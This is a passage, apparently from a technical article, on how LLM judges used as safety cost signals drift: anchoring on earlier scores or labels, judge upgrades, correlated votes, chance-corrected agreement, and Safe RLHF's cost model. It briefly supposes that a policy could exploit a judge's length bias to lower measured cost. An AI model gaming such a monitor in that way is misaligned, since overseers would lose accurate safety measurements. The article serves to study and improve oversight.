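It also can't isolate the effect of the prior score. The full metadata differs from the revision notice in attempt number and layout as well as prior score, and "attempt 4" alone might make an answer look worse. Isolating the score's effect would require another condition with the same layout and an irrelevant number in place of the score. The shifts below compare full metadata with no metadata, so they measure the effect of the whole block.

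### How far the scores moved

The last column converts each shift into a cost, using the rule 1 − s/5 for a quality score s.

| Judge | Change in average score | Change in acceptance rate (percentage points) | Added cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-4.5-Sonnet | −0.706 | −22.29 | 0.141 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.411 | −14.40 | 0.082 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.269 | −4.40 | 0.054 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.254 | −3.06 | 0.051 |
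| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.233 | −8.91 | 0.047 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.072 | −5.74 | 0.014 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.025 | +0.13 | 0.005 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.009 | +4.19 | 0.002 |

For every judge except Llama-3.1-8B, the 95% interval for the change in score lay entirely below zero. Larger judges' scores did not consistently change less. Among the three Llama models, the smallest model's scores changed most and the middle one's changed least. All eight judges date from 2025 or earlier, so newer judges need to be tested separately.

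The change in the acceptance rate depends on how many scores lie just above the 4.0 cutoff, where a small drop puts them below it, so it does not follow from the change in the average score. Llama-3.2-3B's average score fell more than three times as far as Gemma-2-9B's, but its acceptance rate fell only about half as much.

The shift also depended on the task, but changed little with temperature. Averaged over the judges, it was −0.338 for factual questions, −0.322 for summaries and −0.282 for creative writing, but only −0.047 for code review.

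The scale's upper limit can't fully explain why scores fall, even though good answers already score near 5 and have more room to fall than to rise. Kapetanovic and colleagues checked the 60 combinations of judge and task whose average score without metadata was between 3.0 and 4.5. The score fell in 50 of them, and the average change across all 60 was a drop of 0.227.

### Whether the size of the prior score matters

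If language-model judges anchor as people do, a prior score of 1.0 should lower a new rating more than a prior score of 3.9 does. To test this, the researchers ran GPT-4.1 at temperature 0 on one creative-writing answer and recorded the probabilities it assigned to the first digit of its score.

The average score was 5.00 without metadata, 4.80 with the revision notice and 4.36 with full metadata. Without metadata, the judge assigned 92.6% of the probability to a 5 and 7.4% to a 4. With full metadata, it assigned nearly all of the probability to a 4. Changing the prior score in the metadata between 1.0, 2.0, 3.0 and 3.9 made almost no difference.

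The shift looks more like a reaction to being told that the answer had failed before than a pull toward a number. However, the researchers chose this answer because it showed a strong effect, and the pattern did not carry over well to other judges. Llama-3.2-3B showed a weaker version, with a drop of 0.12, and the two larger Llama models' ratings hardly changed.

It did not hold for GPT-4.1 on another task either. To test ways of reducing the effect, the researchers used a single summary, and each extra point of prior score raised its new score by 0.267. A straight line with that slope puts the new score at about 3.42 after a prior score of 1.0 and 4.20 after 3.9, compared with 4.25 without metadata. GPT-4.1 therefore behaved much more like Tversky and Kahneman's subjects on the summary.

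Adding a constant back to the scores might be enough to correct them if only the presence of the metadata affects the new rating. If the size of the prior score also affects it, the correction has to change from answer to answer.

Work on the mechanism is still at an early stage. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Owusu and Feldman that models with low confidence in an answer stay susceptible to anchors even when the answer is correct. The four probes loosely fit this finding, though they are too few to support a firm conclusion. The Llama models put more than 99% of the probability on one digit before the metadata appeared, and their ratings barely moved when it did. GPT-4.1 was less certain beforehand, and its ratings moved a lot.

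### Reasoning and warnings

The tests on the summary compared the ordinary prompt with two versions that each added an instruction for GPT-4.1. The first instruction was to analyze the answer step by step, criterion by criterion, before scoring it. The second was to disregard prior scores, attempt numbers and revision metadata.

| Prompt | Score without metadata | Score with full metadata | Shift |
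|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.245 | 3.817 | −0.429 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 4.458 | 3.825 | −0.633 |
| Warning | 4.500 | 4.043 | −0.457 |

Neither step-by-step reasoning nor the warning reduced the shift, and step-by-step reasoning increased it by about half. Reasoning also made the judge more sensitive to the prior score, raising the slope from 0.267 with the ordinary prompt to 0.506. The warning brought the slope down to almost zero, so the size of the prior score had almost no effect, but the metadata as a whole still lowered the ratings.

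The warning made the judge more lenient in general. Scores with metadata rose from 3.817 to 4.043, which on its own could suggest that the warning had worked, but scores without metadata rose by slightly more, although those prompts contained nothing to disregard. Under the rule 1 − s/5, the warning lowered the cost of the summary without metadata from 0.151 to 0.100, and that change alone would require a new budget.

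This result came from one judge and one summary, but a broader study of anchoring, *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026), also found that giving language models more room to reason did not reduce the bias. Asking a model to restate the anchor before answering lowered the bias on all five test items, but the reduction was not statistically significant, and the bias increased for one model, DeepSeek-V3.

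### Wrong labels in a compliance system

The same thing can happen with categories. Kapetanovic and colleagues at the messaging company Infobip took 441 messages from a system that checks whether marketing campaigns follow the rules. Each had a human label of compliant, drifting or prohibited. An earlier classifier, built on Llama-3-8B, had labelled about half of them correctly.

On the 222 messages that the classifier got wrong, GPT-4.1 gave the right label 21.6% of the time without metadata and 23.0% with a revision notice. When the prompt included the classifier's wrong label, GPT-4.1's accuracy fell to 11.3%. On the 219 messages that the classifier got right, its accuracy dropped from 76.3% without metadata to 68.5% when the researchers supplied a randomly chosen wrong label. GPT-4.1 switched to that wrong label on 17 of the 167 messages it had labelled correctly without metadata.

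The warning worked better here than on the summary. With the warning, accuracy on the 219 messages was 74.4% with or without the wrong label, and only 7 of 163 correct answers switched. On the harder messages, however, the wrong label still reduced the share of corrections from 29.7% to 22.5%. Step-by-step reasoning raised that share to 36.9% without metadata, but it fell to the same 22.5% when the wrong label was present.

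These errors can also make violations look rarer than they are, which is more dangerous. All 219 messages in the second group were drifting or prohibited. With an indicator cost, each one that switches to "compliant" lowers the measured violation rate.

### What the shift would do to a budget

Suppose a developer uses the cost 1 − s/5 and a budget of 0.10. Claude-4.5-Sonnet's shift of −0.706 adds 0.706/5, or about 0.14, to the average cost, which is more than the whole budget. A policy with an average cost of 0.05 would measure 0.19. GPT-4.1's shift adds 0.08 and leaves 0.02 of the budget for actual faults. These figures are calculated from the scores. Kapetanovic and colleagues trained no policy, so nobody has observed the shift's effect on a real multiplier. By this arithmetic, it would push training toward too much caution or make the budget impossible to meet.

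An indicator cost does not help, because the scores move while the cutoff stays fixed. With the cutoff at 4.0, the drop in acceptance raises the average cost by 0.22 for Claude and 0.14 for GPT-4.1, both larger increases than under the linear rule.

Subtracting 0.14 from every measured average would not reliably correct the ratings. The 95% interval for Claude's shift, which reflects how much the result depends on the choice of tasks, runs from −1.139 to −0.245, so the added cost could be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.23. The right correction would also change with the mix of prompts, since the average over all eight judges implies an added cost of about 0.07 for factual questions and 0.01 for code review.

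The effect on average cost would also change during training. If only revised answers carry metadata and half of all judge calls are for revisions, Claude's shift adds 0.07 to the average. As the policy improves, fewer first drafts fail, fewer revisions reach the judge, and the average cost falls partly because fewer prompts contain an old score. The shift also distorts the combined signal, because the same text would receive a cost 0.14 higher as a revision than as a first attempt. If the policy can choose whether to revise, this difference would discourage revising.

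All of this assumes that the earlier scores are low, but a system that keeps every score in the prompt would also show the judge high ones. Kapetanovic and colleagues did not test earlier scores of 4.0 or above. If such scores raise new ratings, the measured cost will be too low and the policy can exceed the real limit.

### When a training loop shows the judge earlier scores

Many training loops never put an earlier score in the judge's prompt. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the policy writes 16 answers to each prompt, and GPT-4o-mini grades them. For one version of the reward, the judge receives the prompt, one answer and a list of criteria, and returns a rating from 1 to 10, which the training code rescales to 0–1. The judge's input contains no earlier score, so the effect that Kapetanovic and colleagues measured can't arise. If a system stores old scores,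 the direct fix is to leave them out of the judge's prompt.

A judge is likely to see an earlier score when the training task involves several rounds of revision, when the judge keeps one conversation open across answers, or when one model's label passes to another model for review. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, describe the usual arrangement as a separate call for each criterion. Asking for all the verdicts in one call is cheaper, but it also exposes the judge to its earlier verdicts as it writes each new one.

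*Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (2024) found that when GPT-3.5-Turbo rated summaries on four qualities in one output, its coherence scores agreed less with experts' scores the later it rated coherence. Some influence from earlier scores is legitimate, since a summary that is poor in one way is often poor in others, but here it was large enough to make the later scores worse.

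A judge's own written critique may also act as an anchor. Zhang and colleagues trained small models with judges that wrote a critique before the verdict, after it, or not at all. With the weaker of their two judges, putting the verdict first gave the best result, or tied for it, in all eight comparisons. They suggest that a mistaken critique can lead the judge to a wrong verdict. Putting the verdict first also made judges mark more criteria as satisfied, so changing the order will probably change the average cost.

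Some developers deliberately include a score in the prompt. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) describes a method that adds a scored example from the same category so that the judge uses the scale more consistently. All four candidate answers to a question get the same example, so none has an unfair advantage. But a budget also compares averages across questions, and the examples differ between questions.

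### The case for showing earlier scores

Kapetanovic and colleagues acknowledge that earlier scores can help human raters calibrate when individual ratings are noisy. The study they cite, *Personalized Prediction of Perceived Message Effectiveness Using Large Language Model-Based Digital Twins* (Han, Devkota and colleagues, 2026), showed earlier scores to language models, not to people. The models received a smoker's personal profile and seven of that person's ratings of anti-smoking messages, then predicted the person's other ratings. Their accuracy was about 12 percentage points higher than with ordinary prompts. This supports the idea that real past ratings carry information about how someone uses a scale, which random ratings can't.

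*MQM Re-Annotation* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence about people. Professional translators marked errors in machine translations, then reviewed a set of existing marks, either their own or someone else's. After the review, separate groups of translators agreed more often about which of two translations was better, with agreement rising from 0.526 to 0.566 for Chinese to English and from 0.572 to 0.659 for English to German. But when the researchers planted false errors among the marks, the translators left 12.8% of the false errors unchanged for Chinese to English and 24.8% for English to German.

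Other studies of people find that earlier information has little or no effect on later ratings. Humphrey-Murto, D'Aoust and colleagues (2025), in *Does learner handover bias ratings, entrustment decisions, and feedback across repeated encounters*, gave 57 physicians a good report, a bad report or no report on a trainee. They found no overall effect on the physicians' ratings of five videos, although some earlier studies had found one. Liu, Jecmen and colleagues, in *Testing for reviewer anchoring in peer review*, had 108 researchers review a paper. Some first scored a version with a weak result and could revise their scores after seeing the correct version. Their revised scores were no lower than those of reviewers who had seen only the correct version.

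A sound earlier score can cancel some of the random error in a single rating, but this matters little for a budget because a training loop already averages over many answers. If each rating has a random error of 0.5 points, the average of 400 independent ratings has an error of about 0.025 points, or 0.005 in cost, but averaging does not remove the shift of 0.14.

The overall level of the ratings can shift even when the ratings get better. Translators who reviewed someone else's error marks deleted between a fifth and a quarter of them but added new marks equal to more than half the original number, so the number of marked errors rose by about a third. Most of the added marks were real errors that the first translator had missed. Still, a limit on errors per document based on the first count would have been too strict for the second, even though the translations hadn't changed.

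## How scores move when the judge or the subject changes

Developers sometimes have to change judges in the middle of a project. Sunkavalli was using twelve judges to grade student essays when the provider withdrew one of them, Claude Sonnet 4, which had graded the Portuguese essays but not the English ones. The study also compared five pairs of older and newer models, each pair from the same provider. Average scores for the same essays shifted in all five pairs, by up to 133 points out of 1,000. If the cost is 1 − s/1000, where s is the score, the largest shift would change the average cost by 0.133, more than twice a budget of 0.05.

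### Replacing the judge

Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, kept the candidate answers fixed and replaced only the judge. They followed two upgrade paths, one through four sizes of Qwen3, from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and one through four successive MiniMax releases, from M2 to M2.7. GLM-5.1 and mimo-v2-pro served as outside comparisons.

Three of the four datasets contain pairs of answers labeled with a human preference: LLMBar (419 pairs designed to mislead judges), PandaLM (894) and a sample from Chatbot Arena (1,997). The fourth, Judge's Verdict, has 200 single answers to technical questions, each graded on a three-level scale. The table shows the share of verdicts that matched the human label.

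| Dataset | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-32B | Best judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar | 0.463 | 0.678 | GLM-5.1, 0.900 |
| PandaLM | 0.779 | 0.769 | MiniMax-M2.7, 0.857 |
| Chatbot Arena | 0.625 | 0.688 | mimo-v2-pro, 0.742 |
| Judge's Verdict | 0.595 | 0.530 | GLM-5.1, 0.680 |

Only two of 18 tests of single upgrade steps showed a significant gain after correction for multiple tests. Both gains came from replacing Qwen3-1.7B with Qwen3-4B, which raised accuracy from 0.463 to 0.617 on LLMBar and also improved it on Chatbot Arena. No MiniMax release changed accuracy on the pairs by more than 0.022.

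Two equally accurate judges may not be interchangeable. If each is right on 80% of pairs but they make different mistakes, they can disagree on as many as 40% of pairs. Accuracy on pairs also doesn't show whether upgrading the judge has changed the average cost.

Irrelevant features affected stronger judges less than weaker ones, but still affected them. On LLMBar, swapping the order of the two answers changed 32% of Qwen3-1.7B's verdicts and 12–15% of the MiniMax models' verdicts. In a test that padded answers with harmless filler, measured verbosity bias was 0.547 for Qwen3-1.7B and about 0.13 for MiniMax.

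Position bias affects a budget only if the costs come from comparisons, since order can't matter when a judge sees one answer at a time. In comparisons, it can matter a lot for safety. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of judges, the judges favored the first position, whichever answer was there, in 14.3% of safety comparisons and the second position in only 1.9%.

Length is a bigger worry, because it can affect single ratings and a policy can easily learn to write longer answers. The evidence conflicts. When people called a *PRIMEAPE* comparison a tie and the judge did not, the judge chose the longer answer 68.7% of the time. But Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, found correlations of at most about 0.01 between length difference and verdict for all 21 judges they tested. They used one prompt and ordinary pairs of answers, so their result doesn't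 rule out an effect of deliberate padding. A developer can test for this by padding some of the policy's answers and having the judge rate them again.

### Why repeated ratings add so little

Yang and colleagues tried to make a judge's verdicts more reliable by asking it several times and taking the majority. The accuracy of Qwen3-1.7B on LLMBar rose from 0.463 with one vote to 0.475 with three and 0.482 with five.

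Majority voting works when the voters make separate mistakes, but a model that misreads an answer once will usually misread it again. If n votes have an average error correlation of ρ, they carry about as much information as this number of independent votes:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

On LLMBar, the correlation between repeated samples was 0.94–0.97 for a Qwen3 judge and 0.66–0.71 for a MiniMax judge. At a correlation of 0.95, five samples are equivalent to 1.04 independent votes. A hundred samples are equivalent to only 1.05, because the number of equivalent votes can't exceed 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation.

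Mixing models helps, but less than the number of models suggests. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.39 among nine judges, which makes them equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. All nine were wrong on the same 5.1% of items. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which used judges to check product data, 21 combinations of model and prompt were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes. Errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, so adding a new prompt for a model already in use helped less than adding a model from a new family.

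A panel of judges can't remove a bias that all its members share. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) compared four judges with two independent clinicians on 50 answers, and all four judges were more permissive than the stricter clinician. The clinicians agreed only moderately with each other, so part of the gap depends on which clinician the judges are compared with.

### Agreement beyond chance

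Developers often justify a choice of judge by its exact-match agreement, the share of items on which it gives the same label as people. Norman and colleagues argue that this overstates a judge's ability, because some matches would happen by luck. They tested 21 judges from nine providers on three benchmarks, making about 541,000 judgments, and reported Cohen's kappa as well:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

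Here p_o is the share of items that the judge and people label the same way, and p_e is the share they would be expected to label the same way by chance. A κ of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a κ of 1 means perfect agreement.

The benchmark RewardBench pairs a better answer with a worse one in random order, so guessing would match the label half the time. GPT-5.4 matched it 94.0% of the time, so its κ, which is agreement corrected for chance, is (0.94 − 0.5)/0.5 = 0.88. The correction lowers the scores of weaker judges more. On JudgeBench, whose labels record which answer is objectively correct, Llama 3.3 70B matched 66.4% of the labels, but its κ was 0.283.

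The largest gaps were on MT-Bench, where exact match exceeded κ by 38.6 percentage points on average. Norman and colleagues attribute this to chance agreement, which can't fully explain it. With three possible labels and a chance rate of one third, 85% agreement gives a κ of 0.775, but they report about 0.48. Their exact-match figure leaves out the pairs that people called ties, which probably explains much of the remaining gap.

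Chance correction is most useful when violations are rare, but even then κ doesn't measure what is needed to set a budget. Suppose 10 of 100 answers are violations.

| Judge's errors | Agreement | κ | Measured violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags nothing | 90% | 0 | 0% |
| Misses 4 violations | 96% | 0.73 | 6% |
| Misses 2 violations and flags 2 harmless answers | 96% | 0.78 | 10% |
| Flags 4 harmless answers | 96% | 0.81 | 14% |

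Kappa is low for the judge that flags nothing, despite its 90% agreement. But the judge with the highest κ overstates the violation rate by 4 percentage points, while the judge with the correct rate has the second-highest κ.

Exact match can also make a judge look worse than it is when the scale has several ordered grades. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), a judge matched experts exactly on only 66.7% of five-level scores but was within one level on 98.5%, and a version of κ that penalizes near misses less was 0.84. The direction of those near misses matters for a budget. If five levels cover costs from 0 to 1, each step is 0.25, so scoring a third of the answers one step too high would add about 0.08 to the average cost.

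### When the subject changes

A judge can be accurate on one kind of question and unreliable on another. Norman and colleagues found that Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of 21 on MT-Bench, which tests agreement with human preferences, but twentieth on JudgeBench.

*When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues, 2025) measured how a judge's error depends on the attribute it is rating. Nine language models answered 1,000 requests for mental-health support. Three people with psychiatric training and four language-model judges rated the answers from 1 to 5 on seven attributes, including safety, empathy and guidance.

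The researchers averaged each model's scores and compared judges with people using the intraclass correlation, both for absolute agreement and for consistency, which ignores a constant offset between raters. The last two columns below convert each average rating s into a cost of (5 − s)/4.

| Judge and attribute | Consistency (95% interval) | Absolute agreement | Bias in points | Cost by people | Cost by judge |
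|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, informativeness | 0.915 (0.830–0.972) | 0.915 | −0.101 | 0.242 | 0.267 |
| GPT-4o, guidance | 0.849 (0.650–0.975) | 0.475 | +0.771 | 0.336 | 0.143 |
| GPT-4o, empathy | 0.835 (0.331–0.891) | 0.288 | +0.817 | 0.261 | 0.056 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, safety | 0.685 (0.333–0.961) | 0.597 | +0.118 | 0.067 | 0.037 |
| o4-mini, safety | 0.259 (0.081–0.703) | 0.117 | +0.251 | 0.071 | 0.008 |

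GPT-4o ranked the models much as people did on guidance and empathy, but rated them about 0.8 points higher. The judges' ratings were too high in 26 of the 28 combinations of judge and attribute.

The bias on safety is low in points, as Badawi and colleagues say, but it is serious for a budget because people gave most answers nearly full marks, so there was little cost to measure. With a budget of 0.05, the answers would fail on safety by the human ratings but pass by all four judges' ratings. The cost calculated from o4-mini's ratings was about a ninth of the cost calculated from the human ratings.

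The intervals are wide partly because they are based on only nine models. On safety, the consistency intervals for all four judges were more than 0.6 wide, so the results can't distinguish a poor judge from a good one. People's average safety scores for the nine models also ranged only from 4.46 to 4.96, and so little variation between models lowers both versions of the correlation. The judges may be better at rating safety than the correlations suggest. The narrow range doesn't explain the bias, which is a difference between averages.

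### What each kind of change does to a budget

A uniform shift in a judge's ratings changes the level a budget enforces. GPT-4o's safety ratings were 0.218 points too high on average, which lowers the cost by about 0.055. If that offset held for every answer, a budget of 0.05 would allow a cost of about 0.105 by the human standard.

A change in scores that differs between subjects can change the result of training even if the average score stays the same. Suppose half the prompts are about health and half are about law, with a single budget of 0.20 covering both. In each subject, the choice is again between the bold policy, with cost 0.4, and the cautious one, with cost 0.1. Using the bold policy for a third of the prompts meets the budget exactly. A new judge then halves every cost in health and raises every cost in law by half.

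| | Health | Law | Pooled average |
|---|---|---|---|
| True cost before retraining | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Measured by the new judge | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Measured after retraining | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| True cost after retraining | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.27 |

The pooled average is 0.20 on the day of the switch, so the developer sees no change. But bold answers now get low cost scores in health and high ones in law. After retraining, the model uses the bold policy for every health prompt but only a ninth of law prompts, and answers the rest cautiously. The log still shows 0.20, while people with health questions face twice the intended cost.

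Constant offsets, by contrast, can leave training unchanged. Suppose health and law questions are equally common, and the judge subtracts 0.05 from every health cost and adds 0.05 to every law cost. The differences between answers to the same prompt would stay the same, and the errors would cancel in the average. But if health questions grew to 80% of the total, the measured average would be 0.03 too low. Separate budgets for each subject would stop one subject from using up the other's allowance, but each would be wrong by the judge's error in that subject.

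One solution is to calibrate the judge within each subject as well as overall. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) uses a strict form of this, called multicalibration, for judges that compare two answers. The method divides verdicts into groups, then divides each group into bands by the judge's confidence. The judge's errors must average roughly zero in every band of every group, so an overestimate in one group can't offset an underestimate in another. The developer has to name the groups in advance and find enough labelled examples for each.

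### Rescoring a frozen set

A developer can measure the effect of switching judges by having the old and new judges score the same fixed set of outputs. Any difference in the scores then comes from the judge. The developer can also compare both sets of scores with human labels on those outputs to see which judge is closer to the human standard.

In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) uses a set of outputs with human labels to find out why a product's scores have changed. The current judge regularly rescores these outputs, mixed in among new ones. If the product gets worse, scores on the new outputs fall, but the gap between the judge's scores and the human labels on the old outputs stays the same. That gap moves if the judge changes. When Li replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash as the judge, the method identified a change of judge in all 60 runs, although the shift was only 0.03 to 0.07 on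 a scale from 0 to 1.

An ordinary test at the 5% level, repeated after every new score, raised a false alarm in 75% of the runs where nothing had changed. Li's method instead uses a measure of evidence that remains valid however often someone checks it.

Rescoring a small set can be enough to detect a large shift. In Sunkavalli's study, rescoring 20 essays was enough to detect four of the five version changes, but detecting the smallest change took about 100. Recalibrating against essays with human grades reduced a false decline from 133 points to 0.1.

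When the budget is tight, comparing two judges takes more outputs. If the difference between their costs has a standard deviation of 0.2 across outputs, the average difference over 20 outputs has a standard error of about 0.045, almost as large as a budget of 0.05. Reducing the standard error to 0.01 takes 400 outputs.

A larger set doesn't help either if its outputs differ from those the judge will rate later. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had old and new versions of several judges score machine-learning research proposals. They compared a frozen set of 48 proposals, half of them chosen as clearly sound or clearly flawed, with a larger pool. The shifts below are in standard deviations of the scores.

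| Change of judge | Frozen set | Larger pool |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.31 more lenient | 0.33 more lenient |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.30 stricter | 0.11 stricter |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.65 more lenient | 0.45 more lenient |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | 0.45 stricter | 0.73 stricter |

The frozen set estimated Qwen's shift well but overstated Gemma's and understated GPT's. For the two GPT models, 12.5% of proposals in the frozen set fell on different sides of the cutoff, compared with 33% in the pool. An order-preserving map fitted to the frozen set reduced the 33% to 19%.

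Gemma's average shift was small because larger shifts in opposite directions nearly cancelled out. The new version was stricter by 0.80 standard deviations on the weakest third of proposals, but more lenient by 0.20 on the middle third and 0.43 on the strongest. A constant correction would become inaccurate during training, because the right correction changes sign as the policy improves. The developer would therefore have to keep adding recent outputs to the frozen set.

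After the upgrade, the Mistral judge gave the same score to 93% of the proposals in the pool, although its written comments still addressed each proposal's particular faults. Adjusting the budget to match the new average would not fix this, because a cost that hardly varies provides almost no training signal for favoring safe answers over harmful ones. On code reviews, the same version still separated good work from bad, so passing a test on one kind of text doesn't show that a judge will work on another.

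### Testing a judge with RAND's harness

A frozen set shows how scores changed, but not what the new judge is reacting to. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for finding this out, which the research organisation RAND released in February 2026. The developer supplies a dataset and a judge (a model and its rubric), and the software generates edited versions of the outputs for the judge to rate.

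*Judge Reliability Harness* tests whether a judge's score stays the same when an edit preserves the meaning and changes when the edit alters it, according to the paper's conference abstract. Edits that preserve meaning include new formatting, paraphrases, and longer or shorter wording. For AI agents, the harness can insert a subtle violation into a record of the agent's actions or correct an existing one. Running the old and new judges on the same tests would show, for example, whether scores shifted because the new judge reacts more strongly to formatting.

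The tests on agents also show why a single accuracy figure is not enough. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were both right 81.3% of the time. Claude missed 31.3% of the violations and wrongly flagged 6.3% of the clean records, while Gemini missed 12.5% and wrongly flagged 25%. If 5% of a policy's outputs contained violations and these error rates held, Claude would flag about 9% of the outputs and Gemini about 28%. The policy would therefore meet a 10% budget with Claude as the judge but exceed it with Gemini.

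These error rates are rough. All of them are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests the test had only 16 records of each kind. One false alarm in 16 is compatible with a true rate from under 1% to about 30%. A developer would need nearly 600 clean records, preferably from the policy's own outputs, to estimate a rate of 6% with a standard error of one percentage point.

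## Safe RLHF, where safety labels fix the zero of the cost scale

Changing the rating scale, including an earlier score in the prompt or switching judges can raise or lower the ratings while the budget stays fixed. One partial remedy is to tie a point on the cost scale to something people can recognize. In an early example, *Safe RLHF* (2023, presented at ICLR 2024), Dai, Pan and colleagues at Peking University asked people whether answers were harmful and trained a cost model whose zero marks the boundary between harmful and harmless.

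Seventy human annotators, not a language-model judge, produced the training labels. They checked each answer against 14 categories of harm, such as violence, privacy violations and self-harm, and called it safe only if it posed no risk in any of them. They also ranked the answers to each prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. Separating the two questions increased agreement, which was 69.00% on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety, but only 61.65% when annotators had to give a single overall preference.

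### Where the zero comes from

Comparisons alone can't supply a zero. The usual way to turn them into scores, the Bradley–Terry model, gives each answer y a score C(y) and uses only the difference between two scores:

P(y₁ is more harmful than y₂) = σ(C(y₁) − C(y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The function σ turns any number into a probability, with σ(0) = 0.5. Scores of 2 and −1 predict the same comparisons as scores of 102 and 99, because both pairs differ by 3. People compare only answers to the same prompt, so the constant added to the scores can differ from prompt to prompt, much as in Lyu and Thompson's argument about rankings.

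Safe RLHF adds an imagined answer y₀ that lies on the boundary between harmful and harmless, and sets its score C(y₀) to 0. Labeling an answer y "harmful" then counts as judging it more harmful than y₀, and this judgment has probability σ(C(y)). The label "harmless" counts as the opposite judgment, with probability σ(−C(y)). The formula uses only the score of y₀, so nobody has to write the answer itself.

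Let y_w be the more harmful answer in a pair and y_l the less harmful one. Let s be +1 for an answer that people called harmful and −1 for one they called harmless. The cost model's loss for the pair, which training tries to make small, is:

loss = −log σ(C(y_w) − C(y_l)) − log σ(s_w C(y_w)) − log σ(s_l C(y_l))

The first term is small when the scores put the two answers in the order people chose. Each of the other two terms is small when one answer's score is on the correct side of zero, and it keeps shrinking as that score moves further from zero. Two answers can still be ranked when both are harmless or both are harmful.

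Suppose the cost model scores a harmful answer 2 and a harmless one −1. The three terms are 0.05, 0.13 and 0.31, for a total of 0.49. Adding 3 to both scores leaves the first term at 0.05 but raises the harmless answer's score to 2 and its label term to 2.13. The total becomes 2.18, so training favors the original zero.

### From every answer to the average

Dai and colleagues first write down the constraint they would like, which is C(y) ≤ 0 for every answer to every prompt. Reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that for all possible answers, so they constrain the average instead:

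E[C(y)] + d ≤ 0

The offset d makes the limit stricter, and the budget is −d. With d = 3, the average score must be −3 or lower.

The multiplier follows a different rule from the additive one described earlier:

ln λ ← ln λ + αλ(E[C(y)] + d)

Here α is a step size, and the training code estimates the average cost with a moving average of recent scores. Because the rule changes the logarithm of λ, the multiplier stays above zero. It also moves very slowly when it is small. If α is 0.04 and the average cost is 2 above the budget, one update raises λ from 1 to about 1.083, but from 0.1 to only about 0.1008. A multiplier that has fallen close to zero would take a long time to recover if costs rose again.

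### Three rounds of training

The researchers started with Alpaca-7B, a small chat model that gave both harmful and harmless answers, and trained it in three rounds to produce Beaver-v1, Beaver-v2 and Beaver-v3. Each round used new answers, new human labels, and new reward and cost models. From the second round on, they also wrote prompts designed to make the current model misbehave.

| Round | Budget | Cost model orders a pair correctly | Cost model puts an answer on the correct side of zero |
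|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 74.47% | 95.62% |
| 2 | −3 | 76.07% | 84.54% |
| 3 | −3 | 74.17% | 85.88% |

The drop in safety classification accuracy after the first round may be due to the new attack prompts or to answers from a policy that had already learned to avoid obvious harm. As in the earlier tests of judges, the accuracy figures don't show whether the errors make the budget stricter or looser.

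People judged 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's answers to the evaluation prompts harmful, compared with 2.45% of Beaver-v3's. They also preferred Beaver-v3's answers for helpfulness, so the model had not become safer by refusing everything. But these results reflect all three rounds, including the new data, so they don't isolate the effect of the constraint.

Comparing Safe RLHF with fixed weights tests the constraint more directly. Dai and colleagues trained policies on the reward minus a fixed multiple of the cost, with weights of 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100, and had GPT-4 compare the policies' answers with Alpaca-7B's. Weights of 0.5 or less, and of 5 or more, improved one goal at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance but still did worse than Safe RLHF.

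This supports letting an algorithm find the weight, but it doesn't prove that a changing weight beats every fixed one. The researchers tested no fixed weights between 2 and 5. If the multiplier settles at some value during training, a weight fixed at that value would give the policy almost the same training signal, but nobody knows the value in advance.

Dai and colleagues also tried using a plain safety classifier's raw scores as the cost, but harmlessness improved much less than with the full cost model. They argue that the comparisons give the policy a direction to move in and the labels determine when it has moved far enough. Training only on yes-or-no labels does little to make a classifier score a severely harmful answer higher than a mildly harmful one. Without the labels, there is no boundary for adjusting the multiplier, and the method reduces to a fixed weight.

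### What a budget of −3 allows

If the cost model gives an answer a score of −3, the modeled chance that people would call it harmful is σ(−3), or about 4.7%. The training code averages the scores, not the probabilities, so a budget of −3 does not limit harmful answers to 4.7%. Policies with the same average score can have very different rates of harm.

| Scores of the policy's answers | Average score | Modeled share of harmful answers |
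|---|---|---|
| All −3 | −3 | 4.7% |
| 70% at −6 and 30% at +4 | −3 | 29.6% |
| 50% at −10 and 50% at +4 | −3 | 49.1% |

All three policies exactly meet the budget, because very safe answers can offset harmful ones. Scores near −10 do occur. PKU-Alignment's *Beaver's Cost Model*, the documentation for the first-round cost model, gives an example that scores −10.75, in which a user writes "hello" and the assistant offers to help.

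A policy with an average score of exactly −3 has a modeled harm rate of at least 4.7%, as long as no answer scores above about 18. This is because σ curves upward below zero, so spreading the scores out around the same average raises the average probability of harm.

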